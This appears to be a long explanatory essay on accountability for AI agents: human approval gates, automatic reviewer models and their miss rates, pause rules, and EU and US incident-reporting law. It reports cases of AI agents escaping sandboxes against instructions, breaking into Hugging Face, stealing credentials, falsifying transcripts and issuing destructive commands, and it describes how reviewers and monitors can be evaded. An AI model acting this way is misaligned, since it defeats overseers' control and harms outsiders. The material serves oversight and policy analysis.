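Strict liability makes a person or company pay for a harm without proof of fault, and it doesn't limit their share to what they could foresee. Removing that limit resolves the contradiction, because the whole of the harm can be assigned to a company that helped to cause it while the other three properties still hold. In the theorem's own version of this solution, the party held responsible is an overseer who may have had no influence on the outcome, which gives up attributability as well. Choosing a company whose decisions contributed to the harm avoids that loss.

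Hu and colleagues' proposal avoids the theorem's result in another way. It treats foreseeability as a yes-or-no test, so a party that should have foreseen a one-in-a-hundred harm can still receive a large share of responsibility. It assigns any remaining responsibility to institutions, which may not have caused the harm in the theorem's sense. A third way to avoid the result is to stop treating responsibility as a fixed amount. In Chockler and Halpern's measure, three reviewers can each score 1, and in the theory of strict answerability, two parties can each owe a full explanation.

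The theorem is still a useful warning to anyone who wants responsibility to follow foresight exactly and also add up to a fixed total. But it doesn't rule out holding someone accountable for harm caused by autonomous agents. The woman whose address leaked could receive compensation from the hearing-aid company even if nobody established which of the 20,000 rounds was decisive.

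## Where should human approval be placed in a long run?

Working out who caused a harm is slow and uncertain, so it is better to stop the agent before the harm occurs. Requiring human approval before the agent shared data with the mailing firm might have kept the woman's new address inside the hearing-aid company. But the agent took about 20,000 actions that week, and approval fatigue would set in long before anyone had reviewed them all, so the company has to choose the few actions that are worth a person's time to review.

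### How much should the user be involved?

The hearing-aid company could have set up the same agent at any of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

| Level | User's role | How the database work would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The administrator looks for duplicates herself and asks the agent for help when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
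| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but regularly asks for her knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her consent |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and press the off-switch |

Most approval gates belong to level 4, where the user can list in advance the actions that need her consent. The paper leaves hard questions about this level open, including how an agent can tell which actions are consequential, and how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier ones. It also points out that level 4 may be little safer than level 5 if the agent needs only one simple approval to produce a risky result.

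The paper proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its model, tools and environment. A new tool, such as a connection to a mailing firm, would require a new certificate. To determine the level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then give it more help in each round until it succeeded. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish a task. A deployer also needs to know how much supervision the agent needs to avoid harm, because it could tidy the whole database without help and still leak an address.

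One level for a whole run is also too coarse. The administrator could reasonably be an observer while the agent corrects postcodes and an approver when it sends data out of the company.

### Five places for a gate

| When the agent must ask | What the gate can catch | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | A bad step, before it takes effect | Thousands of decisions | Harm from steps that each look fine |
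| After making a plan | A wrong goal or method | One decision at the start | Whatever the agent decides later |
| At fixed intervals | Repeated mistakes and gradual drift | Regular reading | Harm between two checks |
| Before irreversible or outward-facing actions | Harm that is about to leave the company's control | Perhaps 160 decisions in the example week | Actions that nobody knew were irreversible |
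| When it reaches a limit on money, time or access | Runaway work | Few decisions, if the limit is well chosen | Cheap, quick actions that do great harm |

Requiring human approval for every action can protect less than requiring it for only a few, because many users get around the checks. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions covered any program in a common language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

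Approving a plan takes much less time, and users do reject many plans. But the plan for the database would probably have repeated the administrator's request to merge duplicates, correct addresses and remove dead entries. Approval would have caught the mistake only if the plan had stated how the agent would decide that two records belonged to one customer. A company can require plans to include this, though the agent may still change its method an hour later.

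Human approval is usually most useful just before an irreversible or outward-facing action, while the company can still prevent the harm. But someone has to know which actions those are. PocketOS didn't know that its key could delete a database, so it would not have listed deletion with that key as an action that needs approval. It is safer to list what the agent may do unattended and have it ask about everything else.

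The agent must also be unable to bypass the approval step. OpenAI describes a model that was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible for a public contest. It was told to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest's rules for submitting results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

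Limiting how long an agent works can reduce risk as well as cost, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. The hearing-aid company could let its agent change up to 500 records a day, or use the mailing connection for one hour after each approval. The limit should cover the main agent and its helpers together, because 20 helpers with separate limits of 500 could change 10,000 records a day. Such limits would not reliably have stopped the letter to the former husband, because it involved only one record and one piece of mail.

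These gates work best in combination. The company could have reviewed the plan on Monday, checked the first 50 merges an hour later, and held each day's outgoing addresses for a single decision on the whole batch. That would have required about seven decisions in a working week.

### How far apart should the checks be?

Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error, and that errors occur independently of one another. The chance of at least one serious error in n unchecked actions is then

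1 − 0.999^n

This is about 10% for 100 actions and about 63% for 1,000. The table applies the formula to a run of 20,000 actions spread evenly over a week, with a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each check.

| Actions between checks | Time between checks | Chance of at least one serious error between checks | Reviewer's time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 10% | 33 hours 20 minutes |
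| 500 | 4 hours 12 minutes | 39% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 24 minutes | 63% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 5,000 | 42 hours | 99% | 40 minutes |

The savings in the last column come mainly from the reviewer reading less carefully or checking only a sample of actions. Ten minutes for 100 actions allows six seconds for each, but ten minutes for 1,000 actions allows only 0.6 seconds. If she spent six seconds on every action, she would need over 33 hours a week regardless of how far apart the reviews were.

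A check helps only if the reviewer recognises the error. The run contains 20 serious errors on average, so if she recognises half of the errors she looks at, she will miss about ten, whether she checks every 100 actions or every 1,000. More frequent checks let her find the other ten sooner. With a check every 100 actions, or 50 minutes, an error goes unreviewed for 25 minutes on average. With a check every 1,000 actions, the average is more than four hours. Finding an error sooner matters if it is spreading through the database, but not if it is in a letter that has already been posted.

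Real errors are not independent. The agent's errors came in a large cluster because it adopted one bad matching rule and applied it thousands of times. Clustering makes an early check more valuable. If 4% of the merges were wrong, a sample of 50 from the first hour would have an 87% chance of including at least one wrong merge, and the reviewer could correct the rule before the agent applied it to the remaining records.

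For many runs, it therefore makes more sense to check soon after the start and again whenever a change could produce a new cluster of errors than to space checks evenly. Such changes include the agent adopting a new rule, the harness summarizing earlier steps, or the provider replacing the model.

### What happens while the agent waits?

The approver needs to see what an action will do. A request to "send 640 address updates" would look less routine if the screen also showed that 200 of the addresses came from merged records and that 30 of those records contained two first names. The company's software could calculate these figures from the database, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's own description.

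The company also has to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers a request for approval. If the agent asks at two in the morning and has to wait, it may sit idle until someone arrives at nine, but if it can proceed without an answer, it may act on a request nobody has seen. Proceeding after a few hours may be reasonable if the company can undo the action. If the action is irreversible, the agent should wait, and it can often do other work in the meantime. The log should show that the request went unanswered, so that an employee who was asleep doesn't appear to have approved it. The person who chose the rule for unanswered requests should be accountable for its consequences.

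Another option is to release the effects in stages. The mailing firm could print 20 of the 640 updated statements first and wait a day for complaints. This would probably reveal a common mistake, but there is only about a 3% chance that the woman's statement would be among the 20. If it were, it would already have gone to the wrong house. For harms like hers, it is better to hold the whole batch inside the company while someone checks it.

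Undo periods need no human decision in advance, but they work only where the company controls the result. They should last longer than the longest time that nobody is watching, which for an ordinary office is a weekend or a public holiday.

Finally, someone must be able to override the approval gate, and it should not always be the person waiting for the work. OpenAI leaves this decision to the user whose session its monitor has paused, who knows the task best but also most wants it finished. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, the user has to leave the automatic-review mode or run the command herself, which makes the decision clearly hers. A sensible rule for most companies would be to let many people stop a run but only a few named people restart it.

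### Setting the rules beforehand

An approval gate deals with one decision at a time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper from September 2026, proposes moving most of the human work to the periods before and after the agent acts. The principal, for whom the agent works, writes down the conditions under which the agent may act, then inspects the results and revises the conditions for the next round. The paper calls this anticipatory oversight and presents it as a complement to approval gates, not a replacement.

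The paper argues that an agent can respond correctly to every immediate reason and still defeat the larger purpose, as when the agent handling a researcher's mail caused a student to lose his supervision. A self-driving car might likewise brake and merge well without accounting for its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A human assistant would learn from training and conversation why supervising students matters, but according to the paper, an agent can't reliably learn it that way, so the principal has to write it down.

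Her document, the normative agenda, has four kinds of content. For the hearing-aid company they might look like this:

- **Purposes:** remove duplicates, but leave a record alone if in doubt.
- **Limits of authority:** never change a record with a privacy flag, and never send an address from a merged record without approval.
- **Considerations:** customers who once shared a home may now need to keep their addresses from each other.
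- **Escalation triggers:** stop and ask before adopting a new matching rule, or when a merged record contains two first names.

The triggers connect the written rules to the approval gates by determining in advance when a person must step in. Other triggers could include high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation or gradual drift in the agent's behavior. Nobody is likely to think of everything at the start, so the agenda should improve with each inspection, according to the paper. The paper also suggests testing a draft in a simulated run first.

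The paper distinguishes four ways this can fail and assigns responsibility for each. In a specification failure, the principal left out something her role required, such as the privacy flags. In a translation failure, she wrote it down but the system didn't put it into a form the agent could use. In a compliance failure, the agent had the rule and acted against it. The system's provider must answer for translation and compliance failures. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compared the agent's work with the agenda. The principal answers for that if she didn't look, and the provider does if the records were unreadable.

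This division is useful, but the boundaries will be hard to draw. Suppose the agenda tells the agent to "be careful with shared households" and the agent merges a couple's records anyway. The provider will say the instruction was too vague, and the company will say the agent ignored it. This dispute is much less likely when a program can check the rule, as with the one about two first names.

The most serious objection is that anticipatory oversight may create an illusion of control. A company can produce agendas, inspection reports and lists of revisions that satisfy an auditor but don't affect the agent. The paper accepts that its framework can't prevent this. It argues that the framework still makes the pretence easier to spot, because the agenda must give reasons as well as rules, inspectors must look at patterns across many actions, and the principal must explain harm even if the paperwork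 is in order.

That reply is only partly convincing, because someone still has to look. The paper's definition of control, under which an agent follows the agenda only if its behavior would change when the agenda changed, suggests a better test. A company can alter a rule in a test run and see whether the agent acts differently. It can also count how often inspections have led to revisions. If they never have, the inspections are probably a formality.

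There is little evidence yet that ordinary users can write good rules. Yan's participants did worse with rules than with individual decisions, though a single simulated day is weak evidence about rules that improve over months. The paper acknowledges that the method takes a lot of time and attention and will fail if the principal's employer doesn't provide them.

### When must a run stop?

OpenAI has since adopted rules for what happens when a monitor finds something alarming in the company's own tests and training runs. According to its incident report from August, OpenAI aims to have the monitoring system notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of an important security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes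 that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong, so the run now stops if they don't understand the alert.

The rule could have made a difference on 19 July, when staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe, and the notice and the investigation had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have been due at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents started reading stored secrets at 14:43.

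Whether it would have changed the decision in June is less clear. Staff might have called that alert false because the scanning came from a test of attacking skills. This depends largely on whether "false" means that the activity didn't happen or that it happened where someone expected it. OpenAI was still defining its severity levels in August. An hour is also too long for harms like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which only a technical limit or a delay can prevent.

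As part of the plan, OpenAI was also still building software to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page, and tools to stop all runs of a given type at once. Its promised rules on who may pause a run will also cover who notifies affected outsiders and who approves a restart, which would have mattered on 7 July.

OpenAI had earlier suspended internal use of a persistent model after the contest submission and similar incidents, according to its July post on long-horizon models. It then built tests from these incidents, trained the model further, added the monitor that can pause a session, and restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the post gives no percentage.

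OpenAI rated every action that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and only a timeout kept the command from running. "Low severity" is a lenient rating for that action, because the outcome was harmless largely by luck.

A pause rule protects only the runs that someone has connected to it. The post appeared on 20 July, the same day OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and reported no serious circumvention since the model's return to internal use. That may well be true, because the monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents and not on research tests such as ExploitGym.

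### Letting another model approve

Coding agents increasingly send their approval requests to a second AI model instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent keeps the same limits on files and network access, and only the reviewer changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions in a typical sample, 9,280 stayed within those limits and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user, who therefore received three requests instead of 720.

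The hearing-aid company shouldn't expect the same ratio. A programmer's agent can do most of its work on a private copy of the code, but an agent that edits a live customer database affects real records with almost every change.

Anthropic's reviewer, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, works in stages. The software allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder without review. A fast filter then approves or blocks everything else, erring towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews it again and reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic's engineers found that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second review reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

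The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewer also doesn't see tool outputs, where an attacker might hide instructions. When the main agent hands work to a helper, the reviewer checks the assignment first, because in the helper's session an order from the main agent looks like one from the user.

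The companies have published the following rates for dangerous actions that their reviewers failed to block.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Anthropic, first version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an outside safety company | 7% |
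| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Hidden instructions to run code or send data out | 0.7% |

The test cases differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for ordinary work because it comes from real sessions. But it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

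In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the reviewer on tasks designed to leave unclear what the user had authorised.

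More outside testing would be welcome. In a test Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode with hidden instructions failed. Willison (2026) would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and they warn that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

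Even a good reviewer leaves substantial risk in a long run. If it catches 83% of serious errors, the chance of an error getting through falls from 0.1% to 0.017% per action. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one getting through falls from 63% to about 16%. Over the 20,000 actions of the database run, it is still about 97%.

With a published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also block about 80 harmless actions in that week. Anthropic's system escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and ends the run if nobody is available. False alarms alone would therefore end an unattended run after about 5,000 actions, a quarter of the way through.

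Both reviewers check for actions that are dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. They weren't designed to catch the mistake at the hearing-aid company, where the administrator had asked for merges. Anthropic's reviewer also doesn't receive what the tools return, so it might have no way to detect that a record contained two first names. A person or a simple program that checks the results would be more likely to catch the mistake.

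### Who is accountable when a model approves?

The reviewing model can't be held accountable, for the same reasons that the agent can't. Its approval is a technical safeguard, like a spending limit, and the people who chose and configured the reviewer remain accountable for relying on it. The log should therefore record which version of the reviewer approved an action and what information it had. Otherwise, someone could later mistake an entry that reads only "approved" for a person's consent.

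The design of Anthropic's reviewer suggests how to divide responsibility. One part of its instructions governs how it interprets commands and consent, and is the same for every customer. Customers can change three other parts, which specify the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. If the hearing-aid company lists the mailing firm as trusted and a bad transfer goes through, the company should explain that choice. If the company's rules prohibited the transfer and the reviewer misread them, the developer should explain the failure. The first case is a specification failure and the second is a compliance failure.

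Defaults complicate the division of responsibility. A company that turns on an automatic reviewer after studying its error rates has made an informed decision and can answer for it, but a user whose software switched automatically may not know that a model now gives the approvals. By making the reviewer the default, Anthropic took over part of a decision that its users used to make, and it should answer for whether that was reasonable. Its own experiment with planted commands is a strong defence of that choice.

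That defence is weaker for high-stakes changes to live systems, because Anthropic tells users to review those themselves. A deployer who leaves them to the reviewer has ignored a published warning. But the warning does little to help a small company where nobody knows enough to review the changes, and the developer can foresee that many customers will be like this.

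## What do current rules require on logs, human oversight and incident reports?

Most of the logs, approval gates and pause rules described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets the most detailed legal requirements for logs and oversight, but these cover only systems it classifies as high-risk and do not apply yet. In the United States, California has required the largest developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027.

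### Is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and its failure could endanger people. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness and policing. Tidying a customer database is not listed, so the Act's duties on logs and oversight would not apply to the hearing-aid company's agent even after they take effect.

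The EU's data-protection law would still apply. The company would normally have to report the leak of the woman's address to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, and tell her too if the leak put her at high risk.

An agent that can do almost any office task is harder to classify, because a system's intended purpose is whatever the provider presents it as being for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address such cases. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the provider of a system with many possible uses must describe them and keep its materials consistent. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, concludes that a developer can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while encouraging them in its marketing.

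Enzai, another vendor, reads the draft as treating a main agent and its helpers as one system if they work towards a high-risk decision. A company then couldn't avoid the duties by dividing the work among several agents. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't avoid them either, because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect the classification. These are all interpretations of a draft, and the two vendors sell help with the rules they are interpreting.

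Suppose the hearing-aid company now uses the same agent to rank applicants for a sales job. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose listed in Annex III becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so a small company could take on a provider's duties without the original provider's information about the system.

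### Which duties apply now?

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
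| Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but in practice the two later dates |
| Reporting serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |

Sources disagree about when Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies. An online edition of *Article 73* gives August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. August 2026 is formally right, because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so providers have nothing to report until those rules apply.

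The National Law Review warns against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, though Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk.

A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk agent on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Agents change often, so the exemption may be short. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change, and providers will have an interest in arguing that it doesn't.

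The Omnibus also makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose model and surrounding software come from the same company. These probably include the large developers' own coding agents. The Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. A company that resists can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But national authorities still supervise outside customers that deploy these systems, so a single harm could require two investigations, one of the developer and one of the deployer.

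### What must the logs contain?

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 12 lists required log entries for only one kind of system, those that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Logs for other systems need only serve the general purposes. A log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without recording the delegation chain or the request as the approver saw it, and without any protection against later editing, though investigators would badly need all three.

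A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs do not show. The paper proposes a minimum record of these interactions. Its reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 never mentions delegation. But it is hard to see how a deployer could monitor an agent that uses helper agents without knowing which agent had authorised which.

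Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months would have been long enough in the RubyGems case, where outsiders took four months to trace the packages to OpenAI. It may be too short for a rejected job applicant who learns a year later that an agent screened out her application. Neither article requires the provider and deployer to combine their logs, so an investigator may have to match the two sets of records.

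### Can anyone oversee an agent as Article 14 requires?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. They must let overseers understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

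*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* objects that the models of oversight behind such laws come from systems with identifiable points where a person can step in, which agents often lack. It suggests that anticipatory oversight, with rules set beforehand and inspection afterwards, still counts as oversight under Article 14 because it reduces risk while the system is operating.

An agent without fixed points for human approval can probably comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article generally lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, and does not require them to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators chose not to require a human decision at a fixed point for other systems, which gives this reading some support.

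Making the stop button work as the Act requires is harder. The IT manager at the hearing-aid company switched off her agent on Thursday afternoon, but the letters still went out. If the agent had been a high-risk system, its provider would have had to consider what counts as a safe state for a half-finished run. A safe state would probably mean that every helper stops too, that no merge is left half done, and that the software holds or recalls outgoing data where it still can.

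*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that a law can guarantee someone the chance to intervene, but not that she has kept the skill to tell when she should. It calls for rules that require reviewers to show they can override the system, rather than just be present.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so an authority could ask a deployer how many planted dangerous requests its staff had refused. If they had refused as few as in Anthropic's experiment, it would be difficult to call the oversight effective, whatever controls the staff had. But the high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no authority has had to decide what counts as effective.

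### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Article 73 will require the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

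The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The provider has two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, ten after a death and fifteen in most other cases. It must report sooner if it establishes before then that its system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. A deployer who discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities.

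A provider that has to report within days can't replay a week's run 200 times first, but Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence that a replay needs, such as the original model and settings. However, the restriction covers changes made as part of the investigation, and its wording does not clearly prevent a routine update the next morning that replaces the model and could destroy the same evidence.

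In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### California and New York

The American state laws target the companies that train the largest models, not particular uses. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New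 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm. The law reserves the term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
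- A developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists essentially the same four for New York. The two states differ mainly in the deadline.

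| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First annual report by the state | 2027 | 2028 |

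In both states, developers can amend their first report if they learn more later. New York's financial regulator may pass reports to other authorities, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Neither law would help the woman whose address leaked, because the hearing-aid company trains no models and one misdirected letter falls far below the reporting threshold for the company's supplier.

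### Would these laws reach an internal test?

California's SB 53 addresses developers' internal use of their models, which a law about products on the market could easily miss. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Under SB 53, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and IRMI, a publisher on risk management, lists the same item for New York. Large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

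The break-in would probably also fail to qualify because, although the agents stole data and credentials, nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. A regulator could argue that the incident was reportable because the agents falsified parts of some transcripts and escaped their isolated environment during a test designed to measure hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

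OpenAI reportedly acknowledged to California's investigators that it had more than 80 incidents of lost control. It may have had no duty to report most of them, because under SB 53 losing control of a model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or injury.

If the break-in qualified, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. If discovery came on 20 July, when staff linked their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, a report to California would have been due on 4 August. But an internal team had seen agents using the message board in May. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, which is a serious omission when one team notices something and another understands it.

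SB 53 may reach internal tests more effectively through another duty, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company responds to critical incidents and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight. Brookings notes that the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. If a company committed in its framework to having staff pause a run after certain alerts and they didn't, the attorney general could act on that failure, whether or not the incident was reportable.

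The EU's AI Act is less suited to such a case. It excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment, so the exercise probably doesn't count as a real-world test, even though they escaped. The duty to report incidents with general-purpose models could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

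A person or company harmed by an incident might never learn about it, even if the incident must be reported. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summary must be anonymised. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. For example, OpenAI could have reported the RubyGems uploads to California within 15 days without telling RubyGems.

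A company must also recognise that it has had an incident before it can report it. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits, which can find a weakness before anyone is hurt. An auditor could check, for example, whether the staff on call know who may stop a run. The audit's findings would depend on what the company has to show the auditor. OpenAI's outside investigators could criticise the agents but had no mandate to examine the staff's decisions.

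### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, has no legal force, but it covers any agent, including the one at the hearing-aid company. It recommends that organisations assess the risks beforehand and limit what an agent can do and access. They should make people meaningfully accountable, in particular by defining checkpoints at which an agent needs approval. They should also test and monitor agents throughout their use, and give users the information and training to use them responsibly.

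This fits agents better than Article 14 because it treats the choice of checkpoints as the central decision. If the hearing-aid company had followed it, someone would at least have had to ask on Monday whether addresses could leave the company without approval, but nobody can fine the company for skipping that question.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for information on securing AI agents, and in February it began an initiative to develop standards for them. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. In the paper, the centre asks how to record an agent's actions so that nobody can alter the record, and how to tie each action to the person who authorised it.

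SB 53 can give such guidance some legal effect. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, so once NIST completes a standard for agents, these developers will have to explain publicly what they have done about it. The many smaller companies that use agents will not have this duty.

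## Who has to pay for the harm, and who should?

Fines and incident reports don't compensate anyone. If the woman whose address leaked has to move house again, she can recover the cost only by bringing a claim against a person or a company. She would rely mostly on laws that predate AI agents.

### Can a company say that the agent did it?

Air Canada tried a version of this defence. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him to buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This advice was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission"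 and ordered Air Canada to pay. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the American law firm Dickinson Wright expects US courts to agree with it. The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent.

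California has put the same idea into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as Anita Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. The defendant may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

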